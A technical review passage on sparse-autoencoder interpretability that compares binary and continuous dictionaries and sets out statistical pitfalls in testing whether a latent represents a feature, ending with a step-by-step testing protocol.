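Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose ran that comparison. They started with TopK autoencoders and transcoders and added one step, which replaces every positive coefficient with 1:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{Binarise}\big[\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ contains the encoder rows and $W_{\text{dec}}$ the decoder columns. Training uses a straight-through estimator, which here replaces the gradient of the step function with that of a smooth S-shaped function.

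They used SmolLM2 models with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and trained most of the dictionaries on 10 billion tokens. Most of their results are for skip-transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the input to the output. That path carries graded information, so even the binary version doesn't pass all its information through on-or-off codes.

Binarising a latent forces it to make the same contribution every time it is active. Suppose its ideal coefficients on three tokens are 1, 2 and 6. The best single value is their average, 3, which leaves squared errors of 4, 1 and 9. Unless other latents make up the difference, the reconstruction gets worse. Reconstruction was worse in the experiments, and substituting the binary version's output into the language model harmed next-token prediction more than substituting the continuous version's.

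The binary latents were easier to interpret on average. Quirke and colleagues had Llama 3.1 describe each latent from examples and then use the description to predict where the latent would be active. In the test where Llama judged a highlighted token, the 135M model's binary skip-transcoders matched or beat the continuous ones at every layer and every value of K. On the 1.7B model, the binary skip-transcoders scored 0.880 on this test and the continuous ones scored 0.779, where 1 is perfect.

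### The effect of very frequent latents

An average over latents counts a latent that is active on half of all tokens the same as one that is active on one token in a million. Quirke and colleagues therefore also weighted the scores by firing rate:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the firing rate of latent i and $s_i$ is its interpretability score. Suppose 99 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while one fires on 50% of tokens and scores 0.3. The ordinary average is 0.89, but the weighted average is 0.40, because most activations belong to the frequent latent. The weighted average is more relevant for explaining what is active on a typical token.

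With weighting, the binary version lost its advantage on the 135M model, and the continuous version often did slightly better. The binary dictionaries had more latents that were active very often, and these tended to be hard to interpret. In layer 9, the most frequent binary latent was active on over half of all tokens, while no continuous latent was active on more than 10%.

The 1.7B model is an exception. Its binary version still scored higher after weighting, with 0.801 against 0.658 on the highlighted-token test. This result comes from a single training run, whereas the smaller model's results are averages over three, but it still casts doubt on the claim that the advantage always disappears.

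### Usefulness for finding concepts

Quirke and colleagues also used sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can identify a labelled concept from a few latents. They ran the test before and after fine-tuning the transcoders to preserve the language model's output. The scores for the 135M model are percentages:

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
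|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

The paper's table shows the binary version doing better at three of the four layers both before and after fine-tuning, although the text describes it as worse before and better afterwards. The differences before fine-tuning are within about two standard errors, so they could be due to chance. The differences afterwards are clearer, especially at layers 9 and 27. After the first layer, discarding the strengths did little harm to identifying these concepts and may have helped.

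A latent's interpretability score poorly predicted how much the latent affected the language model's performance. Quirke and colleagues sorted the binary latents in layer 9 by score, divided them into groups with roughly equal total numbers of activations, and turned off one group at a time. Nearly every group had about the same effect on the model's loss, except for two groups with very high scores, which had a larger effect. The uninterpretable latents therefore carry information that the model uses, and an explanation without them would miss much of what the dictionary contributes.

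### A binary autoencoder with a different objective

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also restrict latents to 0 or 1, but they don't fix how many can be active. They add two penalties, computed over a batch of 512 activations. One discourages latents from being active together. The other is an entropy penalty, which for a latent with firing rate p in the batch is

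$$-p \log_2 p$$

The penalty is 0.5 for a latent active on half of the batch and 0.07 for one active on 1% of it, so it favours rare latents. It is also close to zero, at 0.01, for a latent active on 99% of the batch.

Cho and colleagues compared their autoencoder with several graded ones on Llama 3.2 models. The comparison with TopK shows the main pattern:

| Model and layer | Active latents, TopK | Active latents, binary | Average score, TopK | Average score, binary |
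|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 3,531 | 3,012 | 0.445 | 0.439 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 3,179 | 4,675 | 0.461 | 0.394 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 3,417 | 5,464 | 0.452 | 0.382 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 2,702 | 6,120 | 0.418 | 0.323 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 3,234 | 9,308 | 0.425 | 0.348 |

The binary autoencoder had more active latents than any other in four of the five settings, but its average interpretability score was below TopK's in all five. In the unweighted results of Quirke and colleagues, by contrast, binary latents scored higher. Cho and colleagues suggest that their method finds complex features that are hard to describe in words. They point out that its best 3,500 latents in layer 11 average 0.574, above every other method.

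However, they didn't remove low-scoring latents from the other methods. If we drop only the TopK latents that scored zero, the remaining 2,684 average about 0.575. The binary autoencoder therefore seems to produce a larger number of interpretable latents of about the same quality.

Cho and colleagues also report that their method avoids the very frequent latents that Quirke and colleagues found. The penalties may explain this, but their measure of activity could also hide such latents. They rank the latents on each token by how unusual their values are, and count only the top ten as active. A latent that fires on half of all tokens never has a very unusual value, so it would seldom make the top ten. Comparing the raw firing rates of the two kinds of binary dictionary on the same model would show whether the new objective solves the problem.

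The two studies also seem to disagree about reconstruction. Cho and colleagues found no clear increase in error compared with graded autoencoders. Their method can activate any number of latents, whereas Quirke and colleagues fixed the number, so the extra latents may make up for the missing strengths. Cho and colleagues' method still lost some information. When they rebuilt activations from a different collection of text using only the on-or-off values, the average cosine similarity with the originals was about 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the layer.

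### Where the information goes

Binarising removes the difference between weak and strong activations of the same latent. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information once stored in weak activations moves into very frequent, uninterpretable latents. This is consistent with how often those latents fire and with the finding that uninterpretable latents matter to the model, but the researchers didn't trace any particular information that moved. One could test the idea by checking whether the frequent binary latents predict the weak coefficients of a continuous dictionary trained on the same activations.

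Some of the information may instead go into separate latents for different levels of one property. Cho and colleagues tested a version that combines several bits into one graded strength. With two bits, for example, a latent can have a strength of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. In layer 11, going from one bit to four reduced the reconstruction error by 40% and the number of active latents from 5,464 to 2,841, while the average interpretability score rose slightly from 0.360 to 0.376. One would expect these changes if many of the one-bit latents were levels of the same graded features. More binary latents therefore don't necessarily mean that the dictionary represents more properties.

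Quirke and colleagues think their results support the view that polysemanticity can't be fully removed from neural activations, though they say they can't prove it. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from small models and one way of limiting the number of active latents. The researchers don't recommend binary dictionaries for most purposes, and suggest trying a mixture of binary and continuous latents instead.

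A mixture requires a way to decide which latents need a graded strength. Gao and colleagues replaced each value in their model with one of two fixed levels, depending on which side of a midpoint it fell, and measured how much worse the model did on its task. One could run the same test on a single latent. If the model does just as well, recording the latent as on or off is enough for that task. Otherwise, the explanation has to include the latent's strength.

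## What a finite test set can show about a feature

A researcher who claims that a code represents the names of months has usually seen it active on some tokens and inactive on others. Those tokens are a tiny sample of the text the model could process. How far the claim generalizes depends on the number of examples, and even more on how the researcher chose them.

### A feature as a classifier

One can treat a code or a latent as a classifier, a rule that labels each token as having the feature or not. A code gives this label directly, because the network either selects it or doesn't. A graded measure, such as a cosine or a coefficient, needs a threshold, and a token has the feature under this rule if its value is above the threshold.

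Comparing the answers with correct labels gives true positives (TP), where the answer is rightly yes, false positives (FP), where it is wrongly yes, and false negatives (FN), where it is wrongly no. Three scores follow from these counts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Precision is the share of the classifier's yes answers that are right. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that falls closer to the lower one.

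Suppose four tokens with the feature have cosines of 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15 with a code, and six tokens without it have cosines of 0.35, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0 and −0.10. The scores depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.12 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The lowest threshold has the best F1, but someone who wants clean examples of the feature might still prefer the highest.

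*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) measures how well a description predicts a neuron's activity, rather than how well the neuron detects the described property. This swaps precision and recall, so the paper's "recall" is precision here. F1 is the same either way.

In one example, a neuron is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Someone who saw only the three activating pictures could accept "animal" as readily as "pet", since all three show animals. As a detector of animals, the neuron has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5. Perhaps the most common way to check a description is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which measures only precision.

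Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 evaluation metrics by making the labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including F1 and cosine similarity. Cosine similarity here compares a neuron's activity across all inputs with the labels for those inputs, rather than comparing an activation with a direction. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

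Recall is harder to measure because the researcher must find occurrences of the feature without using the code. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses a language model to generate them. The method prompts the model with 15 short passages that activate a latent, asks for similar texts, and measures the share of these that also activate the latent. Some latents that looked interpretable had only moderate or low scores. The method probably still overestimates recall, because the new texts resemble passages that already activated the latent.

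### Codes against neurons

Tamkin and colleagues compared the precision of state codes (97.1%) with that of the best neurons (70.5%) at equal recall, because a classifier can often raise its precision by answering yes less often. For each code, they set every neuron's threshold to match the code's recall and reported the neuron with the highest precision. Going by these averages, the best neurons produced about 14 times as many false positives as the codes.

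In the language models, where the codes' precision was over 30% higher, the labels came from regular expressions. These are rules for matching strings of characters, such as a 2 followed by three more digits. The first of Tamkin and colleagues' two caveats is that the expressions are imperfect. The one for countries omits some countries and spellings, so when a code is correctly active on an omitted country, it is counted as a false positive. Tamkin and colleagues think this makes the precision of both codes and neurons look too low.

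Second, starting from codes that already looked interpretable may favour the codes, since nobody wrote expressions to suit particular neurons. The researchers argue that searching every neuron for the best match reduces this bias. It probably does, since the best of many neurons also benefits from luck, but the search can only find neurons that happen to fit a pattern designed for a code. (They say they searched "all 410 million neurons", but 410 million is the model's parameter count, and it has far fewer neurons.) The state-machine result is more convincing because the researchers defined the states in advance and knew every label was correct.

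### Dead codes and rare features

A code that is inactive throughout a test may still be active on other text. If it is active on a fraction p of tokens and the tokens are independent, the chance of seeing no activity in n tokens is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. After 10,000 tokens without activity, the code could still be active on about one token in 3,300.

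Tamkin and colleagues counted dead codes on 1,310,720 tokens (10,240 sequences of 128), so "dead" means a firing rate below about 2.3 per million tokens. Templeton and colleagues used 10 million tokens for Claude 3 Sonnet, which lowers the limit to 0.3 per million. A unit that averages one firing per million tokens would have a 27% chance of appearing dead in the first test and almost no chance in the second. The shares of dead units in two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the tests used about the same number of tokens.

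The shorter test is long enough for the state machine. The sequences contain 655,360 states, so each of the 100 states occurs about 6,550 times on average, and each combination of a state and a following digit occurs over 900 times. A code that reliably represented one of these states or combinations would almost certainly have been active. Ordinary text has no complete list of features, and a code for an obscure place name could easily be inactive on 1.3 million tokens by chance. This matters because most codes are rare. In the one-layer story model, code frequencies roughly followed a power law, with a few codes active extremely often and most hardly ever.

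The 3/n rule also assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens in the same passage are related. A football code may be active hundreds of times in one article and never in the next thousand articles. Counting passages instead of tokens is safer. If a code is inactive in 10,240 independent passages, it could still be active in up to 0.03% of passages.

A unit that isn't dead can still activate too rarely to test. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* drew its examples from 10 million tokens. For each latent, it used 40 activating sequences of 256 tokens to write a description and 50 to test it. If these 90 sequences are all different, the latent has to be active in at least 90 of about 39,000 sequences, which requires at least 9 activations per million tokens. If the latent is typically active ten times in a sequence, the minimum rises to 90 per million.

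The paper doesn't explain how it treated latents with fewer activating sequences. If it left them out, its average interpretability scores describe only the more frequent latents. If it tested them on fewer examples, their scores are less certain.

Some rare features may have no latent, so testing every latent would not reveal them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known directions, whose frequencies ranged from about 3 per million examples to 6%. The reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four autoencoders recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most frequent.

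### Base rates

Test sets often contain equal numbers of examples with and without a feature, but few features occur in half of all text. Precision depends heavily on how common the feature is. Let π be the share of tokens that have the feature, R the recall, and F the false-positive rate, which is the share of tokens without the feature on which the code is active. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}$$

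Suppose a code has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 2%:

| How often the feature occurs | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of tokens | 98% | 0.94 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 0.46 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.45% | 0.01 | 98% |

In a million tokens, the rarest feature in the table occurs 100 times, and the code finds 90 of them. But it is also active on 2% of the other 999,900 tokens, about 20,000 false positives. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, obscures these errors because the feature is so rare. A code that was never active would have an accuracy of 99.99%.

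*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* reports F1 instead of accuracy because latents are inactive much more often than they are active. However, it computes F1 on balanced sets of 50 activating and 50 non-activating sequences, which removes that imbalance. In that test, a language model predicts a latent's activity from its description, but the same arithmetic applies, so an F1 of 0.94 on a balanced set could fall to 0.01 on ordinary text.

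A small test set also can't show that a code's false-positive rate is low enough. If the code is inactive on all 50 examples without the feature, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 6% by the 3/n rule. For a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, precision could then be as low as 0.2%, even with perfect recall. Showing that precision is at least 50% would require about 30,000 tokens without the feature and no false positives among them.

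A researcher can estimate precision with less labeling by running the model on ordinary text, drawing a random sample of the tokens on which the code is active, and labeling only those. The share of sampled tokens that have the feature is the estimate. The sample has to be random because the strongest activations often fit a description better than the rest. This sample doesn't help estimate recall, since it contains none of the occurrences that the code missed.

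### Codes that match by luck

A search through many codes can find some that match a small set of labels by chance. Suppose each of 10,000 codes is active or inactive at random, with equal probability, on every example. With five examples that have the feature and five that don't, about ten of the codes would match every label. With twenty examples in total, the expected number falls to about 0.01.

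Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores makes a perfect result by chance more likely. A code with a graded score only has to rank all five examples with the feature above all five without it, and a random ranking has a 1 in 252 chance of doing so. About 40 of the 10,000 codes would therefore look perfect at some threshold by chance.

Held-out examples reveal most codes that matched a feature by chance, but a researcher who also sets a threshold needs three sets of examples: one to choose the code and write its description, a second to set the threshold, and a third to compute the final scores. The threshold needs its own set because it can also fit chance patterns in the data. In the example with ten tokens, a threshold of 0.12 had the best F1 only because one token with the feature happened to have a cosine of 0.15. On new tokens, a different threshold could easily do better. Oikarinen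 and colleagues also recommend evaluating a description on different data from those used to write it.

It is best to divide the data by document. If half of an article about a footballer is in the first set and half in the third, a code for the player's name could pass as a code for football. Researchers can also repeat the whole search with shuffled labels. The best score from that search shows how high a code can score by chance, given how often the real codes are active.

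### A perfect score on template sentences

A separate test set doesn't help much if it closely resembles the data used to choose the codes. A 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, shows this. The researcher used sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and Mary gave a drink to", which should continue with "John", along with counterexamples that did not require this kind of completion. A codebook turned each example into 13 codes, one for the residual stream's initial vector and one for its state after each of the 12 layers.

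The researcher then trained a decision tree, which sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no questions about the codes. With at most six questions, the tree distinguished the name-completion sentences from the counterexamples in the test data with 100% accuracy.

A commenter objected that a perfect score suggested the test sentences were too similar to the training sentences. The commenter asked for a test on a different kind of data, and asked how a simple baseline or a sparse autoencoder would do. The researcher replied that the codebook had learned without labels, so similar errors in training and testing meant only that some codes distinguished the two groups. The researcher added that if those codes also led to the part of the network that performs the task, that would be a fortunate match, not overfitting. The commenter accepted that it might not technically be overfitting, but said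 the test still didn't measure generalization.

The commenter seems right that the test showed the tree hadn't merely memorized sentences, but that it didn't show what the codes represented. If the test used the 200 examples that the researcher had set aside when training the codebook, a perfect score would limit the error rate to about 1.5%, but only for sentences from the same templates.

The researcher's follow-up supports the objection. One of the most useful codes, in the last layer, appeared in over 40% of the name-completion examples. When the researcher converted it back into an activation and read off the model's predictions, the ten most likely next tokens were all names. The code apparently represented "a name comes next", which is much simpler than working out which name it is.

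The researcher then used more closely matched counterexamples, a codebook of only 32 codes, and the separate outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Accuracy fell to 89%. Since several things changed at once, we can't attribute the drop to the counterexamples alone. The most important code was now in an attention layer that earlier research had linked to the task, and replacing that layer's activations on eight prompts supported the link. These findings are better evidence about the network than the perfect score was, although the researcher called the evidence for the code's exact role circumstantial.

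### Random networks as a baseline

A good score may also come from the test text or the method rather than anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a similar failure in brain imaging. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations, and the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses and reporting the uncertainty.

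Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the original models and on versions with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latents. The scores for these judgments were similar for the original and random models in many settings, and they overlapped for the largest model. The gap was larger in small models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

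A random network can score well because it still gives each token a consistent starting vector. For example, an autoencoder can find a latent for the word "the", and the description "the word 'the'" will predict its activity accurately. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

They also measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the random networks, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract features. The interpretability scores don't capture this difference.

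Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. One version had fixed random decoder columns, another had fixed random encoder rows, and a third let each decoder column move only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction. They report that these versions nearly matched ordinary autoencoders:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
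|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding labelled concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A column with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting direction. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the model used, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so such a column could have learned a lot about a real feature. The versions with completely fixed columns or rows are harder to dismiss, though they also had other parts that could learn.

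These results show that a score of 0.90 is weak evidence for a particular dictionary if a partly random one scores 0.87. The latents of a trained network may still be meaningful.

### Misleading activating examples

Examples that activate a latent can suggest the wrong feature, even to a careful reader. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examined latents of Llama 3.1 8B that already had automatic descriptions. One with the description "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent seems to represent the letters "coff" more than the drink. Another, described as being about Morocco, was also active on "morsel" and "morals".

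Such a description can arise because a sample of activating examples may miss rarer words. If "coffee" is 50 times as common as "coffin" in the text and each use of either word is equally likely to activate the latent, 40 random activating examples have a 45% chance of not including "coffin". Choosing only the strongest activations could make "coffin" even rarer. A larger random sample would help, but it is quicker to test words that are spelled like the activating ones and have different meanings.

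Context can mislead in the same way. A latent described as being for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was active after phrases such as "cup of", including in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. A latent for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was just as active on the exposure of a photograph.

The researchers also wrote a list of ten matching words for each of five coffee-related latents in the same layer. If the descriptions distinguished the latents properly, each latent should have been the most active on its own list. This was true of only two of the five.

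One latent's description mentioned climate change, but the latent was active on 96.67% of all tokens. If one token in 1,000 concerns climate change, the latent's precision as a detector of that topic is at most about 0.1%. Counting how often a latent is active would reveal this problem before anyone wrote a description. The paper collects individual cases rather than a representative sample, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

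A test can also miss cases where a latent should activate but doesn't. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* describes a latent for searching that had perfect interpretability scores but was inactive on several uses of words such as "search", including one in a list of book titles. The paper attributes the perfect scores partly to the random choice of non-activating examples. If one sequence in 1,000 contains a missed use of "search", a random sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including one. Non-activating examples that resemble the activating ones would have made the test harder.

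### Effects that examples don't show

Even a perfect description of when a latent is active doesn't tell us how it affects later computation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* studies these effects using the network's weights. An attention head turns each token's vector into a query and a key, and a token attends more to tokens whose keys match its query. The paper multiplies each latent's decoder column by the next layer's query and key matrices to predict how the latent affects attention.

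Some latents concentrated nearly all of a token's predicted attention on a few kinds of target. Others attracted attention from many kinds of query. A list of activating texts wouldn't reveal either role. For example, a latent that is active on commas might mainly make later tokens attend to them.

To check the predictions, the researchers removed a latent's contribution on the text where it was most active. For comparison, they removed another latent that was active at the same position and had a decoder column of similar length, but no predicted attention role. Depending on the model and layer, removing a latent that directed a token's own attention typically changed that attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing the comparison latent. For latents that attracted attention, the effect was typically 9 to 37 times that of the comparison latent.

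Removing any vector changes something, so the matched comparison makes these results fairly convincing. But the researchers tested each latent only where it was most active, and its effect could be much smaller at ordinary activation levels. The method also covers only the next layer's attention, so it would miss any effects later in the network.

Latents can also affect the output directly. The same paper identified latents whose decoder columns promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of the word "trust". In Gemma-2-9B, about a quarter of latents met its criteria, although the share depends on thresholds the researchers chose. Removing one of these latents usually changed the prediction of its main token much more than removing a comparison latent did. Like the evidence from swapping the codes for a state, this evidence comes from changing the network, and collecting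 more activating examples cannot replace it.

### A short testing protocol

A researcher who wants to claim that a code, code set or latent represents a feature could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what counts as the feature before looking at any codes, including difficult cases. For coffee, decide whether "café" and "espresso" count.
2. Divide the documents into three sets. Choose the code with the first and set any threshold with the second.
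3. On the third set, label a random sample of the code's activations to measure precision. Measure recall on occurrences found without using the code, and give the number of examples behind each score.
4. Add near misses, such as "coffin" for coffee, and report their results separately so that they don't distort the estimate of precision on ordinary text.
5. Repeat the test on a different kind of text without changing the code or the threshold.
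6. Run the same search with shuffled labels, on individual neurons, and on a network with random weights.
7. Change the code inside the network and compare the effect with that of a similar code active at the same position.

A feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens will occur only about 100 times in a million random tokens. If the code activates on 90 of those occurrences, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is roughly 83% to 94%, and wider if many of the occurrences come from the same documents.
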